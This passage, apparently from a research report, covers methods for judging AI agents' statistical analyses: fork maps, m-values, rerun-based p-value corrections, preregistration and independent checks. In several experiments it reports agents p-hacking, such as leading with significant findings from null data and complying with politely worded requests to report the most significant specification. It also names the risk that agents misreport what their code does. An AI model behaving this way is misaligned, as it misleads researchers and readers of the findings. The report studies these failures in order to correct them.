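The list of options depends on the model that wrote it. Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole process, and its overall verdict matched the original assessment on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, 46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications supported the published result, compared with 10% in the original assessment. GPT-5.6 Sol did not propose controlling for a trend that began before the event under study. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, and a specialist should also look for missing options.

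### Finding the choices that move the result

Some choices differ between analyses without affecting the answer. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), released in September, describes a system for finding the choices that do affect it. The system starts from finished code and has no list of expected choices. Balaji and colleagues tested it on 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card analyses, all by Sonnet 4.5, and on 19 analyses by human teams.

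Claude models first mark the lines of code that contain a decision, then group lines that do the same thing. They treat options as alternative answers to the same question if a competent analyst could not do both in one script. Balaji and colleagues call a choice between such alternatives a fork. For example, treating skin tone as a continuous scale or as two categories in the main model is a fork. Removing missing values and adding a control variable are separate decisions, because one script can do both.

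The system found 317 forks, but most appeared in only a few analyses. To identify the contested ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options:

1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If analyses split evenly between two options at a fork, the effective number of options is 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If 90% choose one option and 10% the other, it is 1.22. The researchers call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number of options is above 1.5. Seventeen forks met both criteria.

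They then measured how well the choices explained each analysis's verdict. How standard errors were calculated mattered most, accounting for about a quarter of the variation the statistical model could explain. On analyses not used to fit the model, the choices explained 29% of the variation in verdicts but only 8% of the variation in the log odds ratio. This makes sense because different standard errors can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimate.

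These figures show an association, which may not be causal. Some agents had instructions to find support for the hypothesis, which could have influenced both their standard errors and their verdicts. Researchers can test whether a choice affects the conclusion by changing only that choice in existing scripts and rerunning them.

The map also varies between runs. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, the number of forks ranged from 281 to 317. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one complete build appeared again in a second.

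Miao and colleagues used a fixed list of seven types of choice, which makes specifications easier to compare but could miss unexpected choices. In the immigration study, 71% of the 4,392 specifications that passed review gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used recent arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used recent arrivals more often.

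Given these choices for one positive and one negative estimate, a machine-learning model identified the positive one 92% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for a new agent, because Miao and colleagues split the data by specification, not by agent. The Cmbagent team's split had a similar weakness.

### The m-value

A set of logged analyses can also show how unusual one reported result is. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value:

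m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

The comparison usually uses the z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. If three of 200 logged sound analyses give a z-statistic at least as large as the reported one, then m = 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. The doubling allows for results equally unusual in the other direction.

A p-value describes how results would vary if the same analysis were repeated on new data, while the m-value describes how they vary when the same data are analyzed differently. A result can therefore have a very small p-value and still be unusual among the results of reasonable analyses. For example, one human team in the immigration study reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard, but the result's m-value was 0.03.

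The m-value is an estimate too. If the 200 analyses were independent, the count of three could easily have been one or five, which would give an m-value of 0.01 or 0.05. In practice the uncertainty is larger, because an agent that logs 100 specifications makes many of them alike. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs instead of single specifications.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by 42 human teams. If the human results were random draws from the agents' set, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting, though the teams may also have had good reasons to use different methods. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model absent from the agents' set. A small m-value is therefore a reason to ask researchers why they chose their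 analysis, but it does not prove that they searched for a result they wanted.

### Why the m-value depends on the collection

The m-value changes with the set of analyses used for comparison. Suppose that half of the 200 analyses measure the number of immigrants already in each country, half measure recent arrivals, and all three of the large results come from the second half:

| Analyses collected | At least as large | m-value |
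|---|---|---|
| 100 with recent arrivals | 3 | 0.06 |
| The original 200 | 3 | 0.03 |
| The original 200, plus 400 more with existing immigrants | 3 | 0.01 |

The reported result is the same in every row, but the extra 400 analyses make it look more unusual, even if they are near-copies from agents that tend to choose the same method. Someone who wanted a reported result to look typical could instead collect analyses similar to it.

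Anyone who reports an m-value should therefore state which models, prompts and screening rules produced the collection, and ideally fix them before seeing the result in question. Merging near-duplicates and recalculating m with equal weight for each major option also helps. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with GPT-5.4, and for 93% of the human results this did not change whether m was below 0.05. This suggests that the choice between GPT-5.4 and the original model mattered little for this question.

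Adjusting a p-value for an agent's search requires a different calculation from the m-value, one based on rerunning the agent on subsamples of the data.

### Why agreement is not proof

If nearly all the analyses agree, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the choices they varied. It may still be wrong, as it was in the eye study when most runs made the same mistake.

Agents can also agree because they copy one another. After their 150 agents had finished, Gao and Xiao gave them written reviews from other agents. Many revised their methods, but the spread of results hardly changed. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five highest-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of the agents that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports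 had contained a convincing argument for one measure, the agents should have moved mostly in one direction. Agents whose results will count as separate analyses shouldn't see one another's work.

Agents that work separately can still make the same choices. For example, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, although 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance study calculated relative changes instead. The wording of the task may have encouraged this choice. Using models from different companies adds some variety. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents.

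Paper J is the clearest example of why agreement among specifications should not be treated as evidence of truth. Of its 192 valid specifications, 91 gave a significant result in the published direction. Gao and Xiao then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect before the action under study has happened and should find none. The test found an effect in 90 of those 91 specifications.

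## Correcting a p-value for the agent's search

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asking whether it held any interesting patterns. The agent checked every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). But if the dataset had ten unrelated variables and the tests of their 45 pairs were independent, at least one pair would have a p-value of 0.019 or lower about 58% of the time.

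A statistician could correct for this if the agent always tested the same 45 pairs and reported the smallest p-value. But most agents look at the data, fit a few models, and drop or refine an idea depending on what they see, so nobody can list the analyses they would have run if the data had come out differently. Selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with hypotheses chosen and tested on the same data, has only recently begun to cover such searches.

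### How a valid test stops being valid

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that chooses between two analyses. There is no effect to find, so the first analysis's p-value, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent picks the first analysis with probability 1 − p and otherwise picks the second, so it reports the first analysis 99% of the time when p is 0.01 but only 10% of the time when p is 0.90.

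Over all datasets, the agent picks the first analysis half the time. When p is at most 0.05, it does so 97.5% of the time on average. Among the datasets where it reports this analysis, the share with p ≤ 0.05 is therefore

0.05 × 0.975 / 0.5 = 0.0975

The test would still reject 5% of the time if someone ran it on every dataset. But readers see its result only on the datasets where the agent chose it, and on those it rejects 9.75% of the time. Readers could not detect this by checking the code, which is correct, or by reading the agent's report, which may describe the chosen analysis accurately.

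### Significant findings in data with no effects

To see how strongly real agents select, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants at four sites. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings, food insecurity and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

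| Agent | Usable reports | Main finding significant | Significant, with no statement in the opening that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 54% | 25% |

The last column leaves out reports whose opening lines said that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance. The Claude reports often included a clear warning, but a researcher who copied only the p-value into a paper would have left the warning out.

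In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs that GPT-6-Luna had chosen on thousands of new datasets that contained no real effect. The programs found a significant effect 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, so the tests themselves were sound, and nearly all the false findings came from the choice of analysis.

Simulated data might be unusually easy to search, so the team also used real data from three published experiments, on workplace wellness, financial information for mothers and ethical shopping. They shuffled the records of who had received the treatment in the first two and invented a treatment in the third, so again there was no real effect to find. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 99 of 102 datasets.

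Even a short search can do this. *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying such searches, includes a simulated dataset with no effect and 25,920 defensible specifications, of which 1,268 (about 5%) give a significant result. One of its search programs starts from a planned specification, changes one choice at a time to improve the result and stops as soon as the result is significant. It finds a significant result in 64% of datasets with no effect, after trying about 25 specifications.

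### How the wording of a request changes the search

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 working paper by Samuel Asher and colleagues, tested how the wording of a prompt affects the agents' behavior. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, the team ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no effect. When the prompt openly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct. When it asked them to explore alternatives and report the most significant one as an "upper-bound point estimate", both complied, writing nested loops over the available choices and ranking the results by significance.

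An agent's refusal of a blunt request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a more polite one. The prompt in the simulated trials was milder than either of Asher's because it never mentioned significance.

Alizadeh and colleagues found with Claude Code that wording can also change an agent's verdict while barely changing its estimates. Correcting a p-value doesn't help when the agent's verdict doesn't follow from it.

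### Estimating the correction by rerunning the agent

Nobody can write down the rule by which an agent chooses an analysis, but anyone can run the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the choice depends on the p-value:

1. Save the agent's final program and its p-value on the full data, u.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of the original size, and run the saved program on each one.
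3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at most u, and an unfavourable group, where it is higher.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on some subsamples from each group, with the original prompt.
5. Count how often the agent picks the same analysis again. Call this share a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the unfavourable one.

Now consider all the datasets that could arise if there were no effect. Because the test is valid when planned in advance, a share u of them gives a p-value of u or less, and in those the agent picks this analysis with probability a₁. In the remaining 1 − u, it picks the analysis with probability a₀. Among the datasets where the agent reports this analysis, the share with a p-value of u or less is

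corrected p = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

The corrected p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme, counting only the occasions on which the agent would have reported the test, which is what a p-value is supposed to be. Dividing it by the reported p-value, u, gives the selection multiplier. This is the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when the p-value is u or smaller, divided by its overall chance of choosing that analysis.

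Suppose that the agent reports p = 0.03, and that it picks the same analysis in 60% of the favourable reruns and 25% of the unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

0.03 × 0.60 / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.25) = 0.018 / 0.2605 = 0.069

The selection multiplier is 0.069 / 0.03, or about 2.3, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. With the favourable rate fixed at 60%, the correction depends heavily on the other rate:

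| Picked again in unfavourable reruns | Selection multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 33.3 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the agent would have chosen this analysis whatever it showed, so the original p-value needs no correction. In the last row, it would have chosen the analysis only if the result was at least as good as the one reported, so the result provides no evidence.

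The subsamples have to look like real datasets. Statisticians often resample with replacement, which repeats some rows, but an agent might notice the repeats and change its behaviour. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw each row at most once per subsample. They also update the sample size given in the data's documentation, because agents in early trials noticed that it didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain the difference.

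Running the saved program takes little time, but in some of the experiments, rerunning the agent to choose an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

### Tests of the correction

The best test uses an agent whose selection rule is known. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions of support for welfare on immigration, and told it which rule to follow. One regression, named in advance, had the most negative result on the full data, so three different rules all led the agent to report it with p = 0.026:

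| Rule | Picked again, favourable | Picked again, unfavourable | Corrected p-value | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the named regression | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

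The reruns came close to the exact answer each time. The evidence is reasonably good in the first case and nearly worthless in the third, but a reader who saw only the regression and its p-value could not have told the three cases apart.

On the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% with 640 reruns per finding, and to 2.0% with 240. On the altered real data, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. A finding counts as significant here only if the upper 95% confidence limit for its corrected p-value is below 0.05. Each experiment had about 100 datasets, so the true corrected rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. Gunsilius and colleagues give corrected rates on null data only for GPT-6-Luna, the agent that selected most strongly.

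A method that rejected every finding would have a low rate of false findings. This method counts a finding as not significant if none of the 640 reruns picked the original analysis, which happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials. The team therefore also simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment. The corrected test detected a rise of 6.2 percentage points in 49.5% of trials and a rise of 9.6 points in 87.9%, so the method can also confirm real effects.

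### Minimum wages and fast-food jobs

A 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the original data on 410 restaurants, asked them to compare the changes in the two states, and told them to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses they could justify.

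GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase added about three full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's closest regression had found 2.3 (p = 0.055). The team then ran each agent about 3,000 more times on subsamples of 150 restaurants:

| Agent | Reported p-value | Picked again, favourable | Picked again, unfavourable | Multiplier | Corrected p-value (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
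| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 (0.042) |

The three GPT agents' choices depended moderately on the results. Their corrected p-values are all close to 0.05, and it matters little which side of 0.05 each falls on. Sonnet 5.5 reported the largest p-value but had the smallest corrected one, because its choice didn't depend on the result. In 97.1% of its reruns, it declined to lead with the most compelling finding. On the full data, it explained that picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks" would overstate the evidence.

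In the trials with no effects, the prompt asked for a "compelling" finding without the word "statistically", and the same model led with a significant result in 74% of them. A model that does well on one task and prompt may therefore do badly on another.

The reruns also show which choices the GPT-6-Luna agents skewed toward smaller p-values. The two that mattered most were how to count employees and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. The agents chose an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the smallest p-value as when it didn't. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of these analyses methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 checked its verdicts.

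This result fits the distinction *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes between an analyst's ability to use good methods and its resistance to pressure for a particular answer. A reviewer of one finished analysis can judge its method, but can't tell whether the analyst would have chosen a different method if the result had been different.

### An agent that tried to restrain its search

The second application used surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries, from the same source as the immigration study with 73 human teams. A fictional researcher who worked with pro-immigration groups asked GPT-6-Luna whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and asked it to "lead with the most compelling finding".

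At the start, the agent limited itself to six survey questions about welfare. After the first regression, it noted that it was running the others as a "breadth check" and was not letting the results decide when to stop or which model to use. All six estimates were negative. The agent then led with the question about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In countries where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher, this support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.012).

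The result was unwelcome to the client, and the agent did not look for a better one, but it still picked the strongest of six results. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns on favourable subsamples and in 32 of 500 on unfavourable ones. The selection multiplier was 2.42, and the corrected p-value was 0.030. The upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value was below 0.05, so the finding remained significant.

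The result's m-value was 0.23, so it was not unusual among the analyses other agents tried. Such a result can still come from selection, because the m-value doesn't measure how the agent's choice changes with the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Miao and colleagues had given agents beliefs about immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, agents with different beliefs again reached different results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the gap almost disappeared, and none of either model's 40 agents reported a significant result that favoured its assigned belief. This supports the idea that newer models are harder to sway with a stated belief. But resisting a belief evidently doesn't make a model resist a small p-value, because GPT-6-Luna also reported significant findings in 98% of the trials with no effects.

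### When the correction can fail

The method reruns only the agent, so it assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt before seeing the data and then left the agent alone. If the researcher reads the first results and asks the agent to analyze only the women, the reruns leave out that choice, and the corrected p-value may be too small. Anyone who plans to use the correction should save the prompt and supporting files, and let the agent finish without feedback.

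The method also deliberately ignores differences in how runs calculate standard errors. Two runs match if they test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model. In Balaji and colleagues' study of the red-card analyses, the choice of standard errors explained more of the agents' verdicts than any other choice. If an agent tried several kinds of standard error and kept the smallest, the reruns couldn't correct its p-value. The instructions for the simulated trials prevented this by specifying which standard errors to use, and other users should do the same.

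Correcting for the agent's search does not fix a p-value that would have been wrong even in a planned analysis. For example, all the New Jersey restaurants shared one state economy, so in a test that treats them as independent, some other change in New Jersey could look like an effect of the minimum wage.

Subsampling requires independent units, such as the participants in a trial. When people come in groups, the researcher has to draw whole groups, so each immigration rerun used every respondent from 16 of the 46 countries. The current method doesn't cover time series or spatial data, where neighbouring observations depend on one another.

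The size of the subsamples involves a compromise. Large ones resemble the original data too closely, including the quirks that attracted the agent in the first place. Gunsilius and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can distort the agent's rate of choosing an analysis:

√((m / 2n) × ln(1/ρ))

Here m and n are the sizes of the subsample and the full data, and ρ is the chance that the agent picks the analysis on the full data. If subsamples are a tenth of the data and the agent picks the analysis one time in ten, the limit is 34 percentage points. This is a worst case, and the simulations suggest the distortion is usually far smaller, but the proof alone gives little reassurance for subsamples this small. Both applications used subsamples of more than a third of the data.

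Small subsamples have a different problem, because real effects are harder to detect in them. If a competing outcome has a true effect three standard errors from zero on the full data, it will typically be only 0.95 standard errors from zero on a tenth of the data. The agent may favor that outcome in the original run and ignore it in the reruns, so the multiplier measured on subsamples may be wrong for the full data. More reruns would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

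The correction also requires the agent to pick the same analysis in enough reruns to give a reliable match rate. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna did so in 10.1% of favourable reruns but only 0.31% of unfavourable ones. If the reported p-value is 0.01 and 24 of 240 favourable reruns match, the corrected p-value is 1 with no matches among 400 unfavourable reruns, 0.29 with one match and 0.17 with two. Because so few reruns matched, the 95% confidence intervals in this experiment were wide, averaging 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A narrower question makes matches more common, while an instruction like "find me something interesting" may make the correction useless.

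Finally, Gunsilius and colleagues rely on the agent to describe its own work accurately, an assumption they call "trust your agent". After each rerun, the agent writes down its model and hypothesis, then reads the original agent's description and decides whether the two match. If an agent misreports what its code does, the counts are wrong. This is a real risk, since eight runs in the eye study included a variable that the plan excluded. For the minimum-wage data, the team had GPT-6.1-Sol judge the GPT agents' matches, but the model compared only the descriptions and did not check them against the code. A researcher could improve on this by comparing the regression formulas in a random sample of the programs.

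### The agents' own corrections

Agents often apply a correction without being asked. The simplest, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict overall but does the same to the smallest p-value. In the trials with no effects, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models mentioned such a correction for nearly all their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their main result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports gave it in the opening.

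Even a prominent correction would be flawed, because the number of tests depends on the data. These methods are valid only if someone lists the tests before seeing the data, including any that the agent would have run had the results been different. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted anything from 6 to 194. A count of 6 would have given a corrected p-value of 0.16, and any count above 37 would have given 1. Between 25% and 36% of the reruns chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, so that list was incomplete, even though correcting for it already made the result non-significant.

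Correcting a p-value for the number of tests can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine, and it kept 30 of the 49 effects. A correction based on the p-values that the same agent reports for this analysis when there is no effect kept 39.

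In a randomised trial, a better way to allow for the whole search is to shuffle the treatment labels, repeat the search many times, and see how often it finds a result at least as strong. In an example from the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, the best of 1,000 specifications has p = 0.001, but the same search does at least as well on 63.7% of shuffled datasets. This method works well for a scripted search that takes seconds, but with an agent it takes hundreds of full runs. It also tests whether the search found anything at all, not whether a particular finding is real.

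### Fixing the plan or splitting the data

Selection disappears if the researcher fixes the analysis before anyone sees the data. The plan has to cover the sample, outcome, variables, model, standard errors and treatment of missing values, because each one left open gives the agent a choice. An agent can help write the plan if it sees only the description of the variables. Someone should then compare the agent's final code with the plan.

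*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes an extra safeguard for studies that use a language model in the analysis. Researchers register their plan, then run it on the next model released. This limits their search because they can't have tuned their prompts to a model that wasn't yet available. However, an agent that is free to choose its analysis could still select one that gives a favorable result.

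A plan can miss the interesting result. Data splitting avoids this by letting the agent explore one part of the data freely and then running its chosen program once on the rest. Splitting has large practical advantages, although Gunsilius and colleagues object that it restricts the agent. During the exploration, the researcher can talk to the agent as much as they like, and the agent can try any standard errors. Nobody has to trust the agent's description of what it did, because the final test runs the code itself. The agent must not have access to the second part, and the split must keep dependent observations together, as when researchers test a winning method on held-out data.

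The cost is a smaller sample for the final test. These are the chances of detecting the employment effects in the simulated trials. The figures for splitting are rough calculations that assume an even split and an agent that picks employment after 12 months:

| Approach | Effect of 6.2 points | Effect of 9.6 points | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 12-month employment, planned in advance | 79% | 99% | 1 |
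| Even split | about 50% | about 86% | 1 |
| Replay correction | 49.5% | 87.9% | 241 |

The planned test does best, but only because the researcher happened to plan for the right outcome. The figures for splitting are optimistic, because an agent with half the data will sometimes pick an outcome that the programme didn't affect. Even with all the data, GPT-6-Luna did this in 12 of 99 trials with the smaller effect. The replay figures already include such mistakes, so replay probably detects somewhat more real effects than splitting does.

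For a large dataset, that advantage is unlikely to justify 240 extra runs and the added assumptions, so splitting is the better default. Replay makes more sense when the dataset is too small to split, or when an agent has already analysed all of it in a single run with a saved prompt. If the researcher has a specific hypothesis, a fixed plan is better than both.

None of these methods works as intended if the agent has already learned the results in training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its minimum-wage reruns, and still did so in 10.6% after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the variable names, scales and dates. An agent trained on a published result can write a plan that fits it, or choose the right analysis after seeing only half the data. For a famous dataset, a convincing test requires data that could not have been in the model's training set.

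## Independent checks on the method and the claim

A research group can test an agent on a problem the group has solved but not yet published, because no model saw the answer in training. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, Penadés described the problem to Google's AI co-scientist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the agent returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished explanation first. But Penadés already knew the answer and could have unintentionally hinted at it in his description. In a stricter test, someone who didn't know the answer would have written the description.

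No check is independent of everything. What matters is whether it shares the particular thing that might have gone wrong.

### What a check must not share

There are five things to look for, and cases from earlier in this report show what sharing each one can do:

| Shared with the original work | What the check can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search data | Overfitting | The Cmbagent team validated on maps from its training universes and didn't foresee the fall in score on new ones |
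| Score | Faults that the score ignores | A silhouette score is almost perfect for batches that overlap only in pairs |
| Simulator | Errors in the simulated physics | Both lensing holdouts used the same gas model as the training maps |
| Language model | The model's habitual mistakes | Seven of nine Sonnet 4.6 runs counted 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 |
| Person who wants the result | Choices and omissions that favour it | An adviser to the Cmbagent team helped to draft an account of its win that left out the new universes |

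A second reviewer is nearly worthless if it misses mostly the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer overlooks half of what the first one missed, 10% get past. Two copies of the same model could let through close to 20%. Using a model from another company should help, but companies train on much of the same text, so their models' mistakes are probably related too.

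A good check can vary several test conditions at once. Anthropic had agents search for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark kept out of the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over to all three. A method that only improved scores on the original benchmarks would probably have failed the audits.

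### A practical order of checks

It makes sense to do the quick checks first, because a failure there can save the cost of the slow ones.

The first check is to rerun the saved code on a clean machine, which finds missing files, undocumented manual steps and results that change with the random seed. Given the original code, Claude Code reproduced all the immigration results in Alizadeh and colleagues' test. But a program with a bug will usually give the same wrong answer twice, so a successful rerun doesn't show that the method is right.

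The next check is to have another person, or a model from a different company, rebuild the method from its written description. Claude Code matched almost none of those results exactly when it worked without the code, because the published study left out details. A mismatch can therefore come from a bug or from a gap in the description, and both need fixing.

Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, compared four programs that two older models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-70B, had written from one description of a search for Higgs bosons. The programs were supposed to calculate the angle between a pair of tau particles and a pair of jets. One program ran but calculated the angle between the leading tau and the leading jet instead. The two angles can be very different, since two pairs can fly off in exactly opposite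 directions while their leading members are only 90° apart. The other three programs got the angle right, so a comparison of the outputs would have shown that something was wrong. The programs also differed in which jets they checked when discarding events that contained bottom quarks, but this wasn't a bug because the description hadn't specified which jets to check.

The third step is to run the best existing method on the same data with the same splits. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* with Brain Researcher, a system that gives agents brain-imaging tools and rules for using them. The system searched for ways to predict cognition from Human Connectome Project brain scans. Of 104 pipelines that returned a score, the best had a correlation of 0.487 between predicted and actual values. A researcher then froze a related pipeline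 and compared it with a rebuilt version of a published method on ten new splits of the data. The median correlation was 0.332 for the frozen pipeline and 0.235 for the rebuilt method.

The real advantage was therefore about 0.10. Comparing the best search score with the baseline would have given 0.25. Some of the drop may come from the change of pipeline, and the rest from luck in the search. The frozen pipeline won all ten comparisons, but each comparison used a reshuffling of the same people whose data had guided the search, so this is much weaker evidence than ten wins on different groups of people.

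The next check is to run the pipeline on null data and on data with a planted signal. A valid test should find an effect in about 5% of null datasets, and the pipeline should recover a planted signal at roughly its true size. The signal should go into the rawest data available. Claude Opus 4.6 always passed the last stage of the fly analysis when that stage was tested alone, but never in the full pipeline, so a signal planted just before that stage would not have revealed the problem.

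Some data naturally contain a known signal that can be used to check the measurement. *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026) describes an agent for functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood flow in the brain by shining light through the scalp. One standard quality check looks for the heartbeat in the signal, because a sensor that can't detect the pulse shouldn't be trusted to detect a subtler change.

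The fifth check is to keep the result hidden until the analysis choices are fixed, which researchers have to arrange before the work starts. The Dark Energy Survey team did this by testing its analysis on disguised data. In Brain Researcher, a "commitment card" records the question, the allowed analyses and the criteria for success and failure. The software seals the card with a hash, a short code calculated from the card's text, so any later edit to the text changes the code. The hash can show that the plan hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not whether anyone had already seen the results, so someone also has to control access to the data.

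A reviewer should work without the results too. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to list the assumptions in an agent's report and query log. The model may not use or predict how much each assumption affects the result. Without that rule, a reviewer might list only the choices that turned out to matter, or only those that cast doubt on an unwelcome answer.

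The last step is to test the claim on newly collected data. Chen and colleagues used Brain Researcher to study TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses to video, sound and language. The system looked at how the model's layers separate different kinds of sound. The separation between tools and voices changed most, but the change varied between sound collections, so Brain Researcher proposed comparing speech with tools instead. A researcher approved this and fixed the prediction that later layers would bring the two categories closer together.

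The prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons on three new sets of 48 sounds. It also held in three of four collections that the project had never used, but if each collection had a 50% chance of agreeing, at least three would agree 31% of the time. The formal test was inconclusive (corrected p = 0.396). The pattern therefore looks solid for collections like the original ones, but whether it extends to others is uncertain. The finding is about the TRIBE model, and confirming it in people would require brain recordings.

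For many claims, getting new data requires a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two drugs and the AI co-scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI co-scientist's drugs blocked scarring. These tests are a strong independent check on each drug, but weak evidence about who chooses better. If exactly two of the five drugs work, chance alone would put both among the AI co-scientist's three picks 30% of the time.

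### Checks built into the work

Researchers who wait until the end to check an analysis may have to redo most of it. Brain Researcher, released in August 2026, instead tests each proposed tool call against a set of rules before running it. The human researcher decides which analyses are allowed, which checks they must pass and how broad the final claim may be.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with and without the system:

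| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of tool fully correct | 23.3% | 93.6% |
| Average share of required capabilities covered by the first choice | 49.8% | 94.5% |
| Claims with verified supporting evidence | 4.6% | 22.0% |

In the first row, which covers 60 tasks, an agent got credit only if its first action used the right type of analysis and had every capability the task needed. The second row gives partial credit, and shows that the agents without Brain Researcher often chose something partly suitable. The gain is large but may be somewhat inflated, because a co-author helped write the reference answers, which may share vocabulary with Brain Researcher's list of tools. An agent that starts with the right tool can also still use it badly in the rest of the analysis.

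The third row comes from 50 other questions. A claim counted as grounded only if the judges could find the evidence cited for it and agreed that the evidence supported it. Even with Brain Researcher, nearly four in five claims failed. In 65% of the 444 failures that all three judges assessed, a majority of the judges found the evidence real but off-topic. In another 28%, they found it only partly supportive. They didn't judge any of the evidence to be fabricated. Checking that a reference exists would therefore have caught almost none of these failures, so someone has to read the source.

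The three judges were among the seven language models being tested, so they may have favoured their own answers. Chen and colleagues had people check 272 of the verdicts. These checkers agreed with 96% of them, which makes serious favouritism unlikely.

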